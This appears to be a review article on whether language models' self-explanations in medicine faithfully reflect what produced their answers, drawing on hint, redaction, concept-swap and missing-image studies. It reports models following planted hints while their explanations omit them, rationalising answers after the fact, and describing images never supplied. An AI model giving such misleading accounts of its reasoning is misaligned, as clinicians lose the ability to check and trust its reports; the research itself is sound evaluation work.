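# Self-explanations from language models in medicine, education and decision support, and their verification by professionals

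## What is a self-explanation, and what can a professional check in it?

A self-explanation is a text in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes answers by making this prediction repeatedly. The best-known products are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Multimodal models also take images or other data. The World Health Organization has written separate guidance on them, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which notes predictions that they will be widely used in health care and research. Clinical decision support, which is older than both kinds of model, is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, such as a warning that two drugs interact. When a language model does this job, it usually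 gives reasons for its recommendation in fluent prose. Hospitals, schools and public agencies often count on a professional to check a model's self-explanation before anyone acts.

Dermatology is a natural place for the arrangement. A family doctor sends a photograph of a rash or mole with a short note, and a dermatologist replies with a list of likely diagnoses and decides how soon to see the patient. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five multimodal models on hospital consultations of this kind, and all five made enough errors that somebody has to check their answers. GPT-4.1 did best, though newer models have since overtaken it. Its first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 24.65% of cases when it saw only the images, and in 38.93% when it also received the note.

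Suppose a model receives a photograph of a mole on a patient's forearm. It answers "melanoma", the most lethal form of skin cancer, and writes that the mole is asymmetric and has an irregular border. The case is invented, but the reasons are standard. Both belong to the ABCDE criteria (asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter, evolution), which *MelanomaNet* (2025) describes as the established clinical framework for assessing melanoma. *SketchXplain* (2026) explains the first two as uneven halves and ragged edges. A false alarm means a needless biopsy, and a missed melanoma can spread. *MelanomaNet* puts five-year survival above 99% for localized melanoma and below 30% once it has reached distant parts of the body.

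### Self-explanations and what resembles them

A model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which is called a chain-of-thought, or give its reasons once the answer is fixed, which is called a post-hoc rationale. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a chain-of-thought in which a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres. The model notes that it needs the third side, computes 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. For the mole, a chain-of-thought would go from "the left half is larger than the right" to "the edge is ragged" to "melanoma", while a post-hoc rationale would start with "melanoma" and then make the same two remarks.

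A language model computes each new word from the words before it, so its written reasoning can influence its answer only if the reasoning comes first. Even then, the reasoning may have no influence, because the model may in effect have settled on "melanoma" from the photograph before writing any steps. A rationale written after the answer may still accurately describe how the model reached it. A clinician who sees only the finished paragraph may not even know whether the reasoning or the answer was written first.

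Sometimes one model writes about another model's prediction, and the result looks just like a self-explanation. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a system in which one module measures the lesion and a language model, DeepSeek, helps turn the measurements into a report. The report contains phrases like "significant asymmetry (A: 7.70)", where the figure comes from the measuring module. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) shows that such narration can go wrong in two places. The scores may give weight to tests the patient never had. Depending on how the system filled in the missing data, these tests received 12% to 23% of the total weight. The language model may then misreport the scores, for instance by citing a brain scan that nobody performed. A professional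 can at least check the narration against the table of scores, which a self-explanation does not have.

Heat maps and feature scores come from calculations on the model, not from text the model writes, which is a reason to take them seriously. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Scoring methods such as LIME and SHAP give each input (age, blood pressure, a word in the notes) a number that estimates its contribution. However, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that feature scores indicate which features weighed most without revealing what association the model has learned. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of heat maps. If the highlighted area covers a mole, nobody can tell from it whether the border,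 the colour or the size affected the output. A heat map also cannot mark a property of the whole picture, such as its brightness, at any particular location.

### Convincing, faithful, correct, useful

A "good" explanation may mean several things, including one that is plausible or one that is faithful. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many researchers conflated the two and urged them to keep the concepts separate. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who reads a plausible explanation of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the actual basis of the prediction.

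A self-explanation is correct if its statements about the case and the subject are true and support the conclusion, regardless of how the model reached that conclusion. It is useful if the reader decides better with it than without it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on self-explanations, uses "actionability" for a similar idea, the capacity to help people make informed decisions and act on them.

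Each of the four can occur without the others. Suppose the mole is round and smooth-edged and something else in the photograph drove the output, but the text cites asymmetry and an irregular border. This text is only plausible, but the patient believes it because it sounds like what a doctor would say, and asks for a biopsy. A dermatologist who had the photograph would not believe it. Because technical vocabulary can persuade lay readers of claims that experts would reject, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to collect the two groups' judgements separately.

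The numerical weights of a large linear model, an example from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), are an explanation that is only faithful. They are the multipliers the model applies to its inputs, so no explanation could be more faithful. But a clinician given ten thousand multipliers is neither convinced nor helped, and they contain no statement about this mole that could be correct. An explanation that is only correct is more common. In that case the mole really is lopsided and ragged, but the model responded to something else, and the text describes the two features in jargon that the patient distrusts and the dermatologist does not need.

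A self-explanation can be useful even if it has no other merit. For example, if the text calls a plainly round mole lopsided, a clinician can see the mistake and correctly reject the diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a purer case, a system that highlights random content words whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, although they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness.

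Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to define. Barez and colleagues break it into conditions. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps. If the triangle problem came with a false hint that the sides add up to 32, a model might copy 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint, and the steps above it would not be the reason for the answer. The text must also disclose every critical cause of the answer. They also list sound reasoning, but grant that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. Soundness fits better under correctness.

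No readable text could disclose everything, so Jacovi and Goldberg call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a text that omits an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Faithfulness also varied in tests by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Self-explanations from 18 models helped predict how each model would answer similar cases, but 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading.

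### Three checks on one mole

The clinician who reads "asymmetric, irregular border, therefore melanoma" can ask:

1. Are these features in the image?
2. Do they support the diagnosis?
3. Are they what moved the model?

The clinician can answer the first question by comparing the two halves of the mole and following its edge. They can answer the second as far as current knowledge of melanoma allows. Asymmetry and an irregular border are both recognized warning signs, but both also occur in harmless moles.

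These two checks are easy to confuse, but Jiang and colleagues report evidence that an explanation can pass one and fail the other. Dermatologists rated the reasoning of several open models for factuality and for specificity, roughly whether the model picked out the visual features that distinguish one disease from another. The two strongest models often scored near the top of the scale for factuality, whether or not the diagnosis was right. But on the hospital cases, one of them, MedGemma, scored 4.1 to 4.3 for specificity when its diagnosis was right and 1.1 to 1.2 when it was wrong. A model can therefore make accurate statements about dermatology that don't fit the mole in the photograph. A colleague who later reads the text in the patient's file, without the picture, can only judge whether the dermatology is accurate, which is the part these models got right more reliably.

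Neither check covers what the text leaves out. If the mole has also changed colour since the spring and the text doesn't mention it, the clinician has to find that out independently.

A professional cannot answer the third question, whether the explanation reflects what the model responded to, by reading the explanation. Suppose two models receive the same photograph of a mole and produce the same sentence, but one responded to the mole's ragged border and the other to a streak of violet ink that a surgeon had drawn beside it. Because the sentences are identical, no expert could tell the models apart by reading them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. A reader's approval measures only how plausible the explanation is.

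Ink on the skin can mislead an image classifier. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested one on photographs of 130 lesions with and without violet surgical marker. The classifier had European approval as a medical device and was an older kind of program, not a language model. It correctly identified 84.1% of the 107 harmless moles as harmless without ink, but only 45.8% with ink, or about 41 fewer moles. This was probably because melanomas in the training photographs had been marked with ink more often.

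Janizek and colleagues found the same shortcut in a multimodal model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. When they added purple and blue dots to pictures of skin, the model gave "malignant" a higher probability, though on lighter skin this happened only when the prompt contained no worked examples. A related model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave malignancy a lower probability when the background was a face, neck or scalp. Both models are small and open, and the method needs access to a model's internals, so the finding may not hold for large commercial systems.

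Both studies addressed the third question by changing the picture and observing the output. A clinician could try a crude version by cropping out the ink and resubmitting the photograph, but that would be an experiment, which goes beyond reading the explanation. A single repeat would also be weak evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers to the same input, and that trivial changes to a prompt can alter the result.

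### What the reader does with the advice

Adherence means following the model's advice, as when a clinician records "melanoma" after the model has advised it. Recording "harmless mole" instead would override the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. A clinician shows this bias by following the model's advice to refer a patient for surgery despite seeing that the lesion has a smooth border. Confidence calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. A dermatologist who is 80% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses is well calibrated if about eighty of them are right. An explanation can worsen calibration by making readers more confident without making them more accurate.

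Appropriate reliance usually means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this definition until the outcome is known. They call reliance appropriate when a person relies on whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the program's. If a person is right 60% of the time and a program 99.999% of the time, deferring to the program is sensible even on the rare occasion when it errs. Their objection is a good one for judging a clinician's conduct, but the usual definition works well enough for counting what happened in an experiment, where the right answers are known.

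Fok and Weld name two ways explanations can fail to help with such choices. The advice may be wrong but come with a credible reason, so the reader finds nothing in the text to question. Or a careful reader may override correct advice because the reason given for it is bad. The clinician who rejected the diagnosis of the round mole risked making this second mistake.

### Does it matter where the reasons came from?

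Researchers disagree about how much it matters that nobody can answer the third question. Fok and Weld argue that for an isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. Their example is a program that solves a maze by drawing a path to the exit. The user can follow the path and check that it crosses no walls without knowing how the program found it. They add that people often reach a judgement quickly and construct the reasons later, and that these reasons are still useful if they let a listener verify the judgement. Barez and colleagues describe a medical version of this view before responding to it. In their example, a model copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and defends it with textbook knowledge, which a doctor can check.

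They argue that such a text invites too much trust and can hide systematic errors that could be found only by examining the model's actual computation. They also think it is a common mistake to assume that the written reasoning reflects the real reasoning. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, 14 of the 35 medical papers based a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

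Herrewijnen and colleagues want professionals to evaluate self-explanations as arguments, not treat them as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning, yet they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". Taken literally, these positions contradict each other, because an argument that survives a full evaluation is safe to act on whatever produced it.

Whether a professional needs to know what the model responds to probably depends on how fully they can evaluate its answer. A path drawn through a maze proves that there is a way through, but asymmetry and a ragged border only raise suspicion of melanoma, and the diagnosis requires a biopsy. Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks where explanations generally do not enable verification. A clinician who has confirmed both features and is still unsure therefore has to rely on the model's past accuracy.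 How useful that is for this patient depends on what the model responds to. If it has been responding to ink, high accuracy in a clinic that marks suspicious moles is a poor guide to its accuracy in a clinic that does not.

In a variation of the forearm example, the mole has ink beside it. The halves are uneven, the border is ragged, the biopsy confirms melanoma, and the explanation passes every check a clinician can make by reading it. The next patient has a melanoma on the scalp with no ink beside it, and the same model answers "benign" and cites an even border. The clinician may still catch the error by looking at the scalp, but the first patient's explanation gave no warning of it.

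## Does the stated reasoning show what produced the answer?

Researchers test the faithfulness of written explanations by changing the question and checking how the answer changes, much as the ink studies did with photographs. If a model writes that it chose "melanoma" because of a ragged border, its answer should depend on the border in some way. These tests need no access to the model's internals, so anyone can run them on a commercial product. They show how the output responds to the input, which is indirect evidence about how the model produced the answer. Most of the medical tests use MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, many of which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment.

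### Planting a hint

The best-known test comes from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues to questions to push models toward a particular answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in a summary of their own paper, give the example of a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. If the model switches to X and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation has left out what changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) also documented after-the-fact rationalisation in response to realistic prompts without planted cues, at rates that varied widely between commercial models.

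Afolabi and colleagues ran the hint test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each of 100 MedQA questions and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer letter. With a correct hint, each model got 99 or 100 questions right. With a wrong hint, ChatGPT chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Their accuracy fell from around 90% without hints to 26%, 20% and 13%, respectively.

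A simple program then searched the explanations for phrases like "based on the hint". It found none in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations. Claude acknowledged wrong hints in 51 of 100 cases but never acknowledged right ones, although the right hints had changed 11 of its answers. The program may have missed subtle wording, so the true rates could be somewhat higher. Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time, whether or not it acknowledged them.

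The problem is that the explanation defends a wrong answer with medical reasons and leaves out the hint. Following a hint is not a fault in itself. Zaman and Srivastava note that an incomplete explanation need not be unfaithful, but that hardly applies here, because in most of these cases the hint decided the answer. In a clinic, the hint might be a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis. If the model agrees with the letter and cites only the patient's findings, the clinician will think they have an independent second opinion.

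Mayne and colleagues say that the test no longer works because newer models don't follow the cues. They say that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and that its developer, Anthropic, dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is hard to reconcile with the 80% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The type of cue probably explains the difference. A professor's opinion is a claim that a model can weigh against the evidence, whereas a line headed "Hint" looks like part of the task, written by someone who knows the answer.

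But their complaint identifies a real limit. When a model ignores a cue, the test gives no information about its explanations. For example, Afolabi and colleagues put three solved questions before each test question, all with B as the correct answer. A model that had picked up the pattern would choose B even when another answer was correct, but the three models did this in only 1% or 2% of cases. Gemini did worse when B was correct (80%) than when it was not (97%), the opposite of what a pull toward B would produce. No explanation mentioned position, but none needed to, because position had no visible influence. Older models can be less robust. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options for GPT-4o-mini, and its accuracy fell by 38.8 percentage points.

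A hint test can also detect only the influences that researchers thought to plant, as *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath) points out. A model that ignores every planted hint might still be responding to something in a patient's record that nobody suspected.

### Removing the evidence behind a step

In another test on the same 100 questions, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. One question is about a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. The correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder, and the model's three steps quoted the infections, the colouring and the blood cells. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with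 the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. Each replacement removes evidence from the question, and the model has to reason afresh.

They computed four quantities:

- Causal density: for each question, the share of steps whose redaction changed the model's answer, averaged over all questions.
- Damage rate: the share of redactions that made the answer wrong, averaged over the questions the model had first answered correctly.
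- Rescue rate: the share of redactions that made the answer right, averaged over the questions it had first answered wrongly.
- Net flip: the damage rate minus the rescue rate.

Only about one redaction in ten changed the answer (causal density 0.10 to 0.12). Net flip was negative for all three models, and Afolabi and colleagues concluded that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. They took this as likely, though not definitive, evidence of unfaithfulness.

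The negative net flip does not support that conclusion, because the two rates have very different denominators. ChatGPT answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly. Redacting one randomly chosen step in every question would therefore turn about five right answers wrong (5% of 92) and two or three wrong answers right (31% of 8). The last two columns of the table give the same estimates for each model, calculated from the published rates because the paper does not report these counts.

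| Model | Right at first (of 100) | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Reported net flip | Answers harmed (reconstructed) | Answers rescued (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.28 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.16 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

The reconstruction fits the other results. ChatGPT's net loss of about two answers matches the fall in its accuracy from 92% to 90%. (Its printed rates differ by 0.26, not by the reported net flip of 0.28. A rescue rate of 33% would give the reported figure and almost the same counts.) For Claude, the paper's main text reports a fall of 1 point and its appendix a fall of 8, and the reconstruction agrees with the appendix. Redaction therefore harmed more answers than it rescued for every model, nearly twice as many for ChatGPT and more than three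 times as many for the others. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes the removals as helping about as often as they harmed, which also understates the harm.

The rescue rates are also uncertain. ChatGPT's is based on eight questions, and the confidence intervals for Claude's and Gemini's net flip include zero. Wrong answers also tend to come from questions that a model answers inconsistently, so some might have been correct on a second attempt with nothing redacted.

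The low causal density is more interesting, but it is ambiguous. In the example of the six-month-old, redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" left the next sentence intact, which says that he has been hospitalized several times "due to his bacterial infections", so the model lost almost no information. Removing a finding completely can also mislead. Suppose a program diagnoses the syndrome whenever at least two of the three findings are present, and truthfully lists all three as its reasons. Removing any single finding leaves the other two, so the answer never changes, and a faithful explanation gets a causal density of zero. Exam questions and real patients often present several clues to the same diagnosis. For example, a mole that is both lopsided and ragged will still look suspicious if one of these features is hidden.

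Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that redacting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence, because it misses their combined effects. It would help to redact all the cited findings at once, and also to redact findings the model did not cite. If redacting uncited findings changed the answer just as often, the citations would not show which findings mattered.

Xu and colleagues cut a model's chain-of-thought short, deleted a step or swapped a decisive word, and then let the model continue to an answer with the question still visible. Across 14 models, most of them small or old, the median change in accuracy was about zero. On nine open models, asking for reasoning also brought no improvement over asking for the answer directly (the median difference was −0.4 points). The researchers call reasoning that does not drive the answer "decorative", and distinguish it from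 unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. This distinction also matters for interpreting the redaction results, since reasons written after the fact can still be accurate.

### Stability, causes and rewording

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used a similar removal test on 150 MedQA questions and six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Google's medical model MedGemma and a version of DeepSeek-R1. It scored three properties separately.

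To measure stability, the researchers asked each question ten times, converted each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs. The averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.89, where 1 would mean identical. To measure causal faithfulness, they had the model name the clinical concepts behind its answer, removed each from the question in turn, and calculated the share of concepts whose removal changed the answer. To measure robustness, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its content, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. MedGemma kept its answer in 90% of cases and OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, in 49%.

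Overall, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the causal test, with rates by model ranging from 13% for MiniMax to 33% for DeepSeek-R1. Symptoms passed least often (19.2%), followed by pathology (21.2%) and diagnostic findings (26.1%). Treatments (31.1%) and anatomy (31.8%) passed most often. Bolla and colleagues advise clinicians to be wary of explanations that rest mainly on symptoms. This may be sensible, but symptoms could also score low because a question often lists several that support the same answer.

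Concepts cited for correct answers passed the test less often (21.2%) than those cited for wrong ones (39.8%). Scores were also lower when the model answered more consistently. The researchers suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. But chance would produce the same pattern. When a model is unsure, its answer may change between attempts regardless of which concept is removed, and each change counts as proof that the removed concept mattered. Models are also wrong more often when they are unsure, so concepts cited for wrong answers would pass more often by chance.

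In the ten repeats, about 12% of answers to the unchanged questions differed, on average, from the model's usual answer. For OpenBioLLM the figure was 27%, close to its causal faithfulness score of 28%. If its answers varied as much during the removal test, chance could account for nearly all of that score. Bolla and colleagues do not describe a control that repeated the unchanged question and counted changes in the same way. Chance variation makes explanations look more faithful than they are, and redundant clues make them look less faithful, so the true share could be above or below 23.3%.

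In their worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, they count three of the five cited concepts as causal. But two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions the model drew, not findings in the case, so it is unclear what removing them would mean.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. A single model's lists overlapped just as little from one attempt to the next (3% to 14%), so the low overlap between models is weak evidence that they agreed for different reasons. It reflects how loosely models choose or word their concepts more than it reflects differences between them.

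### Changing one clinical concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids two of these weaknesses. It examines everything in the question, including what the explanation leaves out, and repeats each question many times.

In one hiring example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. Its explanations mentioned skills, character and age, but never gender. When researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials, and its explanations still didn't mention gender.

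To do this systematically, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's age or vital signs, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and compute two numbers for every concept. The causal effect measures how far the answers shift. If P(y) is the share of responses that give answer y to the original question and P′(y) the share after the change, the effect is

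Σ P′(y) · log(P′(y) / P(y)),

summed over the possible answers and averaged over the changed versions. It is zero if nothing shifts. If the answers go from 90:10 to 50:50, it is about 0.51. The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and it is negative if they tend to cite the ones that matter least.

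On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 for how well their explanations matched what influenced their answers. One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses fluids and food. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs (effect 0.07), and nearly all mentioned her refusal of treatment (effect 0.10). A clinician would find nothing odd in such an explanation, because the refusal is relevant.

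These scores are rough, with a 90% interval for Claude of 0.01 to 0.59. A correlation also ignores the size of the effects. For the same question, the largest of the three effects on GPT-4o's answers was only 0.04, so GPT-4o's score reflects differences that would hardly matter in practice. The method still changes one concept at a time, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated, so redundant clues remain a problem.

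In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to 20 other MedQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered 92% correctly but scored only 0.17 for faithfulness, and 0.06 when it explained its answer afterwards. They conclude that prompt wording substantially influences faithfulness. This is hard to establish with 20 questions, because most of the intervals include zero and the differences between prompts are small compared with the intervals.

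Xu and colleagues changed concepts too, but checked whether the change appeared in the reasoning as well as in the answer. They turned "mild" into "severe", "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or a child into an elderly patient. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic kind. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute kind and gave the same answer.

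Across the 11 models whose reasoning was available to examine, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. If there is a failure, it is that the text mentioned the new information in only 10.5% of cases. A model may have processed the new information and treated it as irrelevant without mentioning it, and the test would not detect this. That possibility does not explain reasoning that still describes the original case, as in the mountain sickness example.

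Training a model to reason at length did not clearly help. The figure was 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested did better, at 51%, but mainly because its answers changed more often while its reasoning still failed to mention the edit.

### Can a reader predict the next answer?

The tests above check whether an explanation names the right causes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, instead tested whether a reader could use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. In their example, a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers, even though that answer is correct. They found that explanations often misled in this way, and that more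 plausible ones were no more reliable.

Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a score. An observer sees a patient's details, the model's answer and a second patient who differs in one or two details, and predicts the model's answer for the second patient. The observer does this once with the explanation and once without. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

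which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has closed a third of the gap, and the score is 33%.

The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scored between 11% and 37%. This is the best evidence that self-explanations carry some information about how a model behaves. Average scores across the models were highest for diabetes data (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it went against that principle and chose to swerve into the men.

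Most of what the observer learned from a model's explanation was probably the sort of reasoning that any competent model would offer for that answer. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained, although the second model had no access to the first one's workings. Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations were consistently better, which does suggest some self-knowledge.

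In a harder test, Nguyen and colleagues had the model write other inputs that fit its explanation, then checked whether it gave them the same output as the original input. It should do so if the explanation contains everything that mattered. The explanations failed this test, and larger or more accurate models did no better.

The observers in Mayne and colleagues' study were themselves language models, and people seem to benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that added confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time. Medicine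 may be especially difficult. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

### What physicians and laypeople thought of the answers

Afolabi and colleagues also collected human ratings. They had each of their three models answer 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

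The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for medical accuracy (4.03, compared with 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini), and the gap was wider for completeness (4.19, 3.24 and 2.98). They also judged ChatGPT's answers the least likely to do harm. The laypeople trusted all three about equally (3.98, 3.91 and 3.83). They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand and ChatGPT's the hardest, although they thought ChatGPT's gave the clearest steps to take. Agreement within each group was only moderate.

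The physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study rated the quality of the advice, though the paper presents their ratings as an assessment of faithfulness. They couldn't have assessed faithfulness, because they had only the text to go on and the prompt had asked for a concise answer without unnecessary detail, not for the model's reasons.

The ratings are better evidence of what makes laypeople trust an answer. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). ChatGPT's answers showed no such relationship (0.03), but laypeople tended to trust them more when physicians rated them as more logically consistent (0.50). Well-argued ChatGPT answers therefore tended to earn trust whether or not physicians considered them accurate.

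## Do explanations of images describe what is in the image?

Questions about medical images usually come with text, and the text is sometimes enough to answer them. Suppose a model receives a chest X-ray and a referral for a 70-year-old smoker who has been losing weight and coughing up blood. The model could answer "lung cancer" from the referral alone and then write that the X-ray shows a mass with spiky edges in the right lung, because lung cancers often look like that. If the mass is there, the explanation is correct but unfaithful, because the mass didn't influence the answer. If it isn't, the model has hallucinated it. Checking for the mass requires the X-ray and someone trained to read it, whereas in a text-only case anyone with the text can look up the words an explanation cites.

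### Describing images that nobody supplied

The simplest test of whether a model needs an image is to leave it out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, without attaching any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also included instructions like those in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

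The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. Many replies reported a normal image or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease overall, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most frequent diagnoses. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the clinician may therefore get a description of a melanoma instead of an error message.

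Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. Lucky guesses explain part of this, because one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 75% of such questions right with the image would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

The most extreme result came from a small text-only model trained on a large collection of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. None of its explanations can have described an image, because the model could not receive one. It did well by learning regularities in how the benchmark's questions were written, not by luck. A hospital's referrals would probably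 not share these regularities, so the result discredits the benchmark more than it does the commercial models.

*SurgCheck* (2026) traces the problem to hints in the wording of the questions. A model trained on questions about surgical images scored 79.4 on questions about the action under way, and 72.6 without the image. On questions reworded to contain fewer hints, it scored 29.7 even with the image.

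Other models do use the image. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B answered 53.9% of multiple-choice medical questions correctly with the image and 36.5% without it (guessing would give 25%). Results vary among large commercial models. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found no statistically significant benefit from images for GPT-5.1 and a modest one for the Claude models. Gemini 3 Pro read images better, and few of its descriptions of findings received poor ratings.

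### Swapping the image and covering part of it

A missing image is unusual, and a model may behave differently on an ordinary case. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced one patient's X-ray with another's and kept the question the same. The questions were yes-or-no, mostly about whether a finding such as pneumonia was present. When a model had answered a question correctly, the researchers repeated it twice, once with an X-ray that matched the original on that finding (both showed pneumonia, or neither did) and once with an X-ray that did not.

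A model that uses the image should keep its answer after the matching swap and change it after the opposite swap. The score is the percentage of answers that change after the opposite swap minus the percentage that change after the matching one. A model that always behaves as it should scores 100, and one that ignores the image scores 0. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, changed 53.5% of its answers after the opposite swap and 23.9% after the matching one, for a score of 29.6. In a separate test, the researchers blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding.

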